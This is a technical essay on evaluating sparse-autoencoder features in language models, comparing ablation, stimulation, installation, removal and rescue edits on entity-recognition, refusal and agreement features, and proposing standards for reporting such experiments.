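In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) created a standard for a real language model. They used GPT-2 small and the task from Chen and colleagues' and Munigety's experiments, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They described each prompt by the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names appear. For each possible value, such as "the recipient is Mary", they took the average activation on prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts.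 They call these vectors supervised features.

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Anna. To get the correct result for comparison, the researcher runs the model on a prompt that names Anna and copies the activation from that run into the original run. Edit accuracy is the share of edits that produce the same next word as this copied activation.

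Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs against the same standard. Each edit could remove one SAE feature and add another, setting the added feature to its activation on the prompt that names Anna. This combines an ablation with a stimulation at a natural value. They also measured how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed, since replacing all of it would match the copy without isolating the name. Gated and TopK SAEs, two newer types, came close to the supervised features when trained on prompts for this task. The older type did much worse, and worse still when trained on general text.

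The older SAEs trained on the task had nevertheless passed tests of sufficiency and necessity for their features as a whole. The sufficiency test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures what fraction of the usual logit difference, about 3.3, remains. The necessity test removes the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the SAE's error term, and compares the damage with that from mean ablation. If mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3 and removing the reconstruction lowers it to 0.6, the necessity score is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9. An SAE can do well on both tests because its features jointly carry the right information, even if no single feature represents a name and can be edited on its own.

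Supervised features are a good standard only if the researcher chooses attributes that the model uses. For this task, earlier work had identified the relevant attributes and attention heads, and all the prompts follow templates. No comparable list exists for open-ended behaviour such as refusal.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li do not need such a list because they use pairs of inputs that naturally differ in the behaviour. In their main example, the target input asks about an entity the model does not know, and the comparison input asks the same type of question about one it does know. The model declines to answer the target input more often.

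Let Y(c, z) be the outcome on input c when the feature has value z. The target input is c₁, with natural value z₁, and the comparison input is c₀, with natural value z₀. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited runs:

N = Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)

Installation writes the target's value into the comparison input, and removal writes the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express the average effect of each as a fraction of the natural contrast:

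- installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / N
- removal = [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / N

An installation score of 1 means the feature's value alone reproduces the average behaviour on the target input. A removal score of 1 means replacing the value eliminates the whole difference.

Installation resembles stimulation and removal resembles ablation, but the two edits move the feature between the same two values in opposite directions. If the feature and the rest of the input contribute separately to the outcome, the scores are equal however much the dose-response curve bends. The difference between them is:

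installation − removal = [Y(c₀, z₁) + Y(c₁, z₀) − Y(c₀, z₀) − Y(c₁, z₁)] / N

This is nonzero only if the feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, as it does in OR and AND circuits. The asymmetry D, by contrast, can also come from a bend in the curve or from edits of different sizes.

Downstream rescue tests whether an effect passes through the feature. The researcher edits an earlier part of the model on the target input, which changes both the feature and the behaviour. With that edit still in place, the researcher restores the feature to its natural value and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns. If Y(early) is the outcome under the earlier edit and Y(restored) is the outcome after restoration, then:

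- rescue = [Y(restored) − Y(early)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(early)]

Che and Li treat the installation score as a measure of sufficiency. They measure how much the model uses a feature by taking the larger of the removal and rescue scores, because a backup can mask a feature's effect in one test but not the other. The larger of two noisy scores tends to be too high, so the separate scores are more informative.

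### Features for known and unknown entities

The main features that Che and Li tested come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Gemma 2 recognises names. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then chose the SAE features that best separated the two groups across all four categories.

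Ferrando and colleagues stimulated the unknown-entity feature on 100 questions about unknown entities by adding 400 to 550 units of its decoder direction, about twice the length of the model's state. The 2-billion-parameter chat model then declined to answer almost every question. They also removed the direction by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along it, and the model declined far less often.

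The weight edit removes much more than ablating the SAE feature would, because it deletes whatever any component writes along that direction, at every layer and token, even where the feature is inactive. Results from the two arms are consistent about the direction's influence, but they don't show how much depends on the SAE feature's normal values.

Che and Li repeated the stimulation at 400 units on 400 questions. They used a language model to judge abstention, the share of responses that give no real answer because they decline, express uncertainty or reject the question's premise. Abstention rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original study had looked for set phrases instead. Scored that way, the same responses show a rise from 32.5% to 92.3%, so the choice of scoring method changes the measured effect by about 14 percentage points.

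This steering takes the feature far outside its natural range. At the last token of the entity's name, it raised the median activation from 4.8 to 117.8, while the highest natural value on 400 similar questions was 31.7. Che and Li therefore tested two activations at that token only. The lower, 15.5, is about the 95th percentile of the feature's natural values, and the higher, 117.8, is the median under the original steering.

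| Activation at the name's last token | Abstention | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 37.0% | – |
| 15.5 | 38.5% | +1.5 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8 | 49.0% | +12.0 |

Che and Li conclude that the feature clearly changes behaviour only when pushed beyond its natural range. This describes the results correctly, but the size of the edits could explain the difference. From the median of 4.8, the smaller edit raises the activation by 10.7 and the larger one by 113. If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, the larger edit's 12.0 points would imply 12.0 × 10.7/113 = 1.1 points for the smaller one, close to the 1.5 measured. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that extreme values trigger a mechanism that natural values do not. It does show that raising the feature to a high natural value at this token adds little abstention, probably no more than 4 points.

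The number of edited tokens matters too. At the same activation, editing only the name's last token added 12 points, while the original method of editing every token from there to the end of the prompt added 46. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but their baselines differ by only 4 points.

A second experiment tested the feature for known entities on 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole state at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). This is strong evidence that the feature is not the source of the gain, because the whole-state copy shows that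 the relevant information is present at that token.

Edits within the natural range can also have large effects. When Che and Li set a refusal direction to its average on prompts that instruct the model to refuse, refusals rose by 29 points on 100 prompts. The small effects of the entity features are therefore unlikely to mean that such edits are generally weak.

### Opposite asymmetries in two models

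An SAE may divide a concept badly even if the model represents it along a single direction. Che and Li therefore also calculated a known–unknown direction for Gemma 2 2B-IT and another for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, each as a difference between averages. At one layer and one token, they swapped each input's position along the direction with that of its matched input. The table shows the resulting abstention rates.

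| Input and feature value | Llama (400 pairs) | Gemma (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, natural value | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Known entity, value from unknown entity | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Unknown entity, value from known entity | 71.8% | 41.2% |
| Unknown entity, natural value | 74.8% | 58.1% |

In Llama, the natural contrast is 44.75 points. Installation accounts for 40 of them (a score of 0.89), so giving a known entity the value from an unknown one is almost enough to make the model abstain. Removal accounts for only 3 (a score of 0.07), because the model still abstains on unknown entities without that value. In Gemma, installation scores 0.27 and removal 0.61, so abstention on unknown entities depends more on the direction than in Llama, but installing the direction has less effect.

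Testing only installation would make the direction look important in Llama and minor in Gemma, and testing only removal would reverse that ranking. In log-odds, installation has about eleven times the effect of removal in Llama and half the effect of removal in Gemma. Because log-odds have no ceiling, ceiling effects don't explain these asymmetries.

Llama's results look like an OR circuit, in which other parts of the state also signal that the entity is unknown, but the rescue test fits this reading less well. An edit at layer 12 reduced abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249 out of 400, and restoring the direction at layer 15 brought back only 13 of the lost 50, a score of 0.26. In a simple OR circuit, restoring one sufficient signal should bring back nearly all of them. Perhaps the layer 12 edit left much of the direction's value intact, so there was little to restore, or it disrupted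 something else that abstention requires.

The next table compares these directions with the SAE features and gives 95% intervals in brackets. The agreement set is 147 SAE features that other researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on the two entity features.

| Feature or set | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
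|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | – |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | – |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Agreement set, Pythia | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

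With 148 pairs, the intervals for the two entity features are wide. The best estimates are small, but the unknown-entity feature could still account for a third of the contrast. The results for the Gemma direction are clearer because removing it has a larger effect.

Only the agreement set scores highly on every test. The outcome is the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb after prefixes such as "The nurse" and "The nurses". The natural contrast is 7.3 logits. Che and Li wrote new test sentences with 58 groups of nouns because the published ones reused the vocabulary that the original researchers had used to label the features. Random sets with the same number of features and similar activity changed the outcome by at most 0.65 logits, although the edits to the agreement set were only about twice as large as the edits to the random sets.

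High scores are easier to reach with this set than with a single feature at one layer, because its features lie at six points in the network, including the output of the last layer, from which the model calculates the logits. Editing that output changes the answer almost directly. The scores therefore show that the set as a whole carries grammatical number, but not that every part of it is needed or that the early features matter as much as the late ones.

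### Ways of writing a value into the model

The scores also depend on how the researcher writes a feature's value into the state. Suppose a feature's decoder direction is (1, 0), and its encoder calculates the activation as 0.6 times the state's first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. A researcher who wants to raise the activation from 0 to 3 has several options.

| Edit | Change to the state | Encoder's result |
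|---|---|---|
| Add 3 units of the decoder direction | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Add enough of the decoder direction for a result of 3 | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Make the smallest change that gives a result of 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 |

If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the second edit has almost three times the effect of the third, though the encoder gives the same activation for both.

Che and Li compared two such rules on the agreement set. The decoder update adds the requested change in each activation along its decoder direction, like the first edit in the table. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the state that makes the encoder return the requested activations to within 0.001. It matched those activations far more closely than the decoder update did, but reproduced less of the behaviour.

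| Update rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

This happens because later layers read the state, not the encoder's result. An edit can produce the intended encoder result by moving the state in directions that the feature does not normally use. Removal and installation score equally with the decoder update, but removal appears more effective with the other rule, so the choice of rule can also create an asymmetry.

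The natural contrast helps to judge the edits here, since the decoder update comes closer to the behaviour on a real target input. Accuracy would not have shown this, because after installation the model preferred the right verb in 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder update and 230 with the encoder-constrained update. The average error in the logit difference was 0.6 with the decoder update and 1.5 with the encoder-constrained one. As with steering strength, a researcher should still choose the rule on separate data.

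For the single Gemma features, Che and Li used the method in the second row of the toy table, which is why the unknown-entity feature needed the 3.5-fold push mentioned earlier. Raising the feature from 4.8 to 15.5 therefore moved the state by about 38 units along the decoder direction, rather than 11. This makes the small effect on abstention more convincing, because even an oversized push did little. It also means that the encoder can give a natural value for an unnatural state.

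### Natural values in unnatural states

Installation puts a natural value into a state that otherwise comes from a different input. In the entity experiments, the edited state may combine the model's stored facts about a famous player with a signal that the player is unknown, a combination that perhaps no real prompt produces. Copying the whole state avoids this problem at the edited token but no longer isolates the feature. Che and Li acknowledge this limit and treat a high score as evidence for the edit they tested, not as proof that they have found the model's mechanism.

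The choice of pairs matters for the same reason. "The nurse" and "The nurses" differ only in grammatical number, but a known and an unknown film also differ in their titles and in everything the model associates with them. The natural contrast for entities may therefore include more than the effect of familiarity, so a low score could mean that the feature captures familiarity well but familiarity explains only part of the contrast.

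A feature whose removal has little effect at one layer and token may still have a large role elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit acted throughout the network and sharply reduced refusals, whereas removing the same feature's value at a single token accounted for 0.07 of the contrast. The difference may come from the wider scope of the weight edit, from its effect on everything else written along that direction, or from later components that compensate for the single-token edit. Removing the value at progressively more tokens and layers, with a matching control each time, would help separate these causes.

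### Detecting a concept without controlling the behaviour

Other studies of entity recognition have found a similar mismatch between detection and control. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that perfectly separated real entities from made-up ones from layer 5 onwards. Steering along it increased fabrication instead of making the model decline questions about made-up entities. A refusal direction controlled the behaviour but was a weak detector. The pattern held in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

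Similar directions can have very different effects under strong steering. When Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, one kind of refusal rose from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. The rotated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, but 100 units of it include 26 units at right angles to the original. Bal's audit used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90, which allows up to 44 units at right angles for every 100.

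*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a replication on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. One SAE feature correctly ranked a known and an unknown entity in about 81% of pairs, and simple classifiers trained on the model's states did about as well. However, steering with a single feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse.

Ablating 200 features together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of the same size. The effect was therefore specific by the usual standard for controls, but it made the model invent more answers. When Vicentino had another language model check the answers, the share of wrong answers on known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The starting rate of 8% is surprisingly low for entities classed as known, so the questions may have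 been hard or the judging model strict.

Feature labels can also be wrong, and then neither ablation nor stimulation tests the intended concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines SAE features that are more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text. These features might respond to reasoning or only to phrases that accompany it, such as "Let's break down". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in activation and inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text.

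Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes small effects easier to find. However, in their main experiments, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that the inserted words had not activated. A language model proposed an explanation for each feature and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that strongly activates the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that barely activate it. None of the features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

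This is good evidence that a difference in activity does not justify the label "reasoning", but weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist, partly because the definition is strict and the search for counterexamples could run for ten rounds. Testing a feature already known to represent some kind of reasoning would have shown whether the procedure can give a positive result, as the refusal direction did for Che and Li. The researchers also note that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case a test of single features would miss it.

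They stimulated three of the features in Gemma 3 12B by adding twice each feature's maximum activation, and measured accuracy on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The unedited model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. The table lists the changes under stimulation, in percentage points.

| Stimulated feature | Change on AIME | Change on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
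| 1053 | −6.7 | −24.3 |
| 0 | −16.7 | −17.7 |
| 578 | 0 | −4.6 |

GPQA accuracy fell by 24 points for one feature and 18 for another, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. The drops may show that the features interfere with reasoning, or only that stimulation at twice the maximum damages the model. Stimulating random features by the same amount would help distinguish the two, and ablating the three features on the same questions would test whether the model needs them at their natural values.

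## What a report of such a comparison should contain

A report should first state why the researchers compared ablation with stimulation. Some researchers want to control a model, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests more often. Others want to explain it, by finding out whether it normally uses a particular feature when it refuses. One experiment can serve both purposes, but each needs different evidence.

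If the goal is to control the model's behavior, any strength that works is acceptable, even one far outside the feature's natural range. Readers need to know how well the edit works on new prompts at that strength, what else it changes, and whether a simpler method such as prompting works as well.

An explanation is a claim about what the model does with the values a feature takes on ordinary inputs, so the edits have to use those values. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that successful steering identifies a "control handle", but that a researcher needs further evidence, such as similar effects on other kinds of input, to say that the model represents the concept.

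### The reporting procedure

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Feature, SAE, layer, edited tokens and the formula for writing the value | Each of these can change the effect severalfold |
| Strength in natural units, such as multiples of the feature's median, and the distance moved | "Ten times" means little without a unit |
| The activation the encoder returns after the edit | It may differ from the requested value |
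| The natural range, and the texts used to measure it | Readers can then tell ordinary values from extreme ones |
| The outcome at several strengths, including zero and double | Three points can miss a plateau or a peak |
| Ablation with at least two replacement values | The effect may come from the replacement |
| Both effects separately, before any gap | The gap does not show which edit produced it |
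| Matched control edits at every strength | General disturbance tends to grow with strength |
| Fluency in every condition | Broken text can look like success or failure |
| Number of prompts, intervals, and choices fixed in advance | Chance and selection can create a gap |

For a feature that is usually inactive, zero ablation and mean ablation are almost the same edit, so a value from a matched input is a better second replacement value.

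Che and Li set a tolerance in advance for the difference between the requested and achieved activations, and did not score edits that exceeded it. They also ran no-op controls, in which they requested no change to the feature. If the output changes in such a control, something is wrong with the editing procedure.

The dose-response curve should include side effects as well as the intended outcome. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that applies criteria from several sciences to SAE features, criticises existing studies for rarely measuring fluency or factual accuracy at each dose and for not establishing the lowest strength that has a reliable effect. The page's own sample curve shows why measured values matter. In it, the Golden Gate Bridge feature produces incoherent text from ten times its typical activation, but Anthropic's demonstration worked at ten times the maximum. The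 page gives no data that would resolve the contradiction.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much a result can depend on intervention strength. It compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. Each test swapped some internal activations between two images in both networks and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. The best simplified version agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

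The choice of outcome measure also mattered more under strong interventions. At swap rates up to 20%, three measures of agreement gave overlapping intervals. At 50%, two of them gave clearly different scores, 0.67 and 0.58. Asiaee recommends reporting both weak and strong interventions. He swapped activations rather than editing SAE features, but a gap measured at one stimulation strength likewise doesn't show what happens at other strengths.

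If a language model judges the outcome, people should check a sample of its labels. Che and Li did this with 574 responses. Their judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on other responses, was 0.94.

### Sample size and choices fixed in advance

For an average outcome between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a number of runs, n, that is always enough for an interval of plus or minus ε:

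n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the interval misses the true value. With a risk of 5%, an interval of ±5 percentage points needs 738 runs and one of ±3 points needs 2,050. These counts are for one average, and a gap combines several averages, so it needs more runs unless the researcher tests the same prompts in every condition and the results vary together.

The formula works only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every 100 runs and stops when it looks good has many chances of a false positive. Asiaee describes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version gives ±4.6 points after 5,000 runs, compared with ±1.9 for a single check.

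A more complex version of the interval is narrower when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's tests of circuits in GPT-2 small, where the average scores were about 0.97, it was about ±0.5 points after 2,000 runs, compared with ±7.0 for the simpler version. The reduction would be smaller for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time, because that outcome varies much more.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, shows how to fix choices before seeing the results. For each model, the researchers committed a dated document to git before calculating any result on the held-out data. It specified the data split, the layers to test, the method for calculating the direction, six predictions, and the score at which each prediction would pass. They then reported every result, including the failures.

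Munigety also lists hypotheses fixed in advance, but one of them allows ablation to damage the answer, weaken it or have no effect, so it rules out very little. He announces five hypotheses and then lists seven. A dated public document could help explain the discrepancy. A study of ablation and stimulation should fix the strengths, replacement values, controls, outcome and main comparison in advance. It can still report unexpected results if it labels them as exploratory.

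### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A feature has a median activation of 4 and a 99th percentile of 9. The behaviour studied occurs in 40% of unedited runs. A researcher sets the feature to 0, 8 and 40, and makes control edits of matching size along random directions. The effects are changes from the unedited rate, in percentage points.

| Activation | Feature edit | Control edit | Effect of feature edit | Effect of control edit | Difference |
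|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 39% | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| 8 | 41% | 40% | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 40 | 75% | 58% | +35 | +18 | +17 |

An abstract might report a gap of 41 points, between 75% and 34%. The next table shows what happens to that gap. As before, a fall in the behaviour counts as a positive ablation effect.

| Comparison | Ablation effect | Stimulation effect | Total gap | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
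| 0 and 40, before controls | 6 | 35 | 41 | 29 |
| 0 and 40, after controls | 5 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| 0 and 8, after controls | 5 | 1 | 6 | −4 |

Subtracting the controls reduces the gap from 41 to 22 points, and staying within the natural range reduces it to 6. Stimulation appears more important than ablation at 40, but less important when both edits move the median activation by 4 units.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* recommends asking whether a number justifies the sentence written about it. In this example, the numbers justify the following sentences:

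| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Total gap of 41 | The behaviour is 41 points more common with the feature at 40 than at zero. |
| Total gap of 22 | Just over half of that gap remains after subtracting the effects of control edits. |
| Ablation effect of 5 | Removing the feature makes the behaviour slightly less common than a control edit does. |
| Stimulation effect of 17 | Pushing the feature far beyond its natural range induces the behaviour more often than a control edit does. |
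| Stimulation effect of 1 | Raising the feature to a high natural value has little or no effect on average. |
| Total gap of 6 | Within the natural range, the feature has at most a modest influence on these prompts. |

The word "modest" in the last row depends on the sample size. If the researcher used 400 prompts and treated the conditions as separate samples, the 95% intervals would be about ±9 points for the gap of 22 and ±10 for the gap of 6. The larger gap would then be clearly above zero, but the smaller gap and the reversal of the asymmetry might both be due to chance.

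Comparing the results prompt by prompt can narrow the confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. Suppose ablation removes the behaviour on 30 of 400 prompts and introduces it on 6. The rate falls by 6 points, with an interval of about 3 to 9. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give an interval of −1 to 13. The paper should therefore report how many prompts changed in each direction as well as the two rates.

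Setting the feature to 8 doubles it only where its activation is 4. Doubling every activation would make ablation and stimulation equal in size on each input, but any activation above 4.5 would then exceed 9, the 99th percentile. One solution is to double each activation and report results separately for the inputs where the doubled value is at most 9.

### Causal claims and their assumptions

Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for matching claims to evidence. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association (the feature is active when the model refuses), intervention (editing the feature changes refusal) and counterfactuals (on this prompt, the model would have refused if the feature had been different). Authors who use the checklist state the exact quantity they measured, the rung their method reaches and the rung their claim requires. They also list the explanations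 they have not ruled out, the variations they tested, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

In the invented example, the quantity could be "the change in the rate of the behaviour when the feature is set to zero at every token". The evidence and the claim are then both about an intervention. Calling the feature necessary would be a stronger claim, because Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about individual inputs.

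A researcher can easily test part of that claim in a neural network by running the same prompt with and without the edit. Ablation stopped the behaviour on 30 of the 160 prompts that originally produced it, so the feature was not necessary on the other 130, at least under this edit. Showing that the feature is the mechanism behind the behaviour is much harder, because other features may have the same effect.

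Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. This figure is uncertain because the share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven language models classified the same claims, and the models' agreement on claim strength fell below the level the researchers had set in advance. The wording rules are also inconsistent about "encodes". The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, but the rules for classifying claims put "encodes" on the top rung. Naming the edit and the measured change is safer than relying on such verbs.

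Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, as economists often do. Their proposal has five parts:

- State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or association.
- Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
- Test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
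- Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

One assumption behind a feature edit is that the model uses the feature as a unit, and that the feature is not a product of how the SAE divides up the state. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Repeating the edits with a second SAE would test this assumption.

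Another assumption is that ablation removes all the information about the concept. A classifier trained on the edited states can test this. If the classifier detects the concept, the 5-point effect in the example still describes that feature but may understate the concept's importance.

The evidence that authors omit such assumptions is weaker than Lin and Liu's headline suggests. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in 10 selected papers or in a further 30, but they classified the 30 from abstracts and basic details, which can hardly show whether the main text contains such a section. The 10 papers are more informative because Lin and Liu searched their main texts. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four did not state them.

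### Disagreement about checklists

One objection is that practical success is enough. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that researchers should judge their methods by performance on well-chosen tasks. They reply that success on one task may not carry over to new inputs, and cite steering vectors that became unreliable on unfamiliar data. This is a good reason to test a steering method on more varied prompts, but not a reason for someone who only wants control to identify the model's natural mechanism.

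Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal language, so a paper can escape their rule by replacing "causes" with a vaguer verb, even though its claim needs the same evidence. "Steering increases refusal" is a causal claim even if the goal is purely practical. A better rule would depend on what the reader is expected to believe or do.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimal guidelines that researchers can debate and revise, in response to the concern that fixed standards are premature or would discourage new methods. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same behaviour in conflicting ways. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and agreed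 on the minimum information that each experiment should report.

Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu accept that authors may fill an assumptions section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for this. Measured values at each strength, with controls, are harder to replace with stock phrases, so they should come first if space is short.

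A report's wording also does not determine whether its result is reliable. Joshi and colleagues describe a paper that claimed more than its method supported, though several groups replicated its findings. A checklist helps readers find the relevant evidence, but they still have to judge it.

### Cost and a minimum version

A full sweep can take a lot of compute. Testing a feature and five control directions at seven edited values each, plus one unedited run, takes 43 runs per prompt, or 17,200 runs for 400 prompts. If the model writes long answers that another model has to judge, few researchers will do this for many features.

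Measuring a logit takes much less compute than generating text, because it needs only one pass through the model for each prompt and edit. Munigety ran all his experiments on GPT-2 small in about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor. A researcher could therefore measure logits at every strength in the sweep and generate text at only a few.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to use one control direction per prompt, with different directions for different prompts. This estimates the average control effect with one extra run per edit. It gives less information about how much the effect varies between directions, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a feature is exceptional.

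A minimum version for a claim about normal function would contain:

- the feature, SAE, layer, tokens and formula for the edit
- the median and a high percentile of the feature's natural activations
- the outcome in the unedited model, at zero, at a second replacement value, and at one raised value within the natural range
- the activation reached, a matched control and a fluency measure for each edit
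- both effects with intervals, the number of prompts, and a note of which choices came before the results.

The minimum version takes seven runs per prompt, or 2,800 for 400 prompts. If the headline result uses a stronger edit, that edit and its control add two runs per prompt, for a total of 3,600. The minimum version cannot locate a plateau or a peak, so its conclusions should refer only to the values tested.

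A study can omit the ablation runs and the test of a raised value within the natural range if its only claim is that stimulating the feature can control the model's behavior. It should instead test the chosen strength on new and more varied prompts, measure side effects on those prompts, and compare the results with those from prompting.
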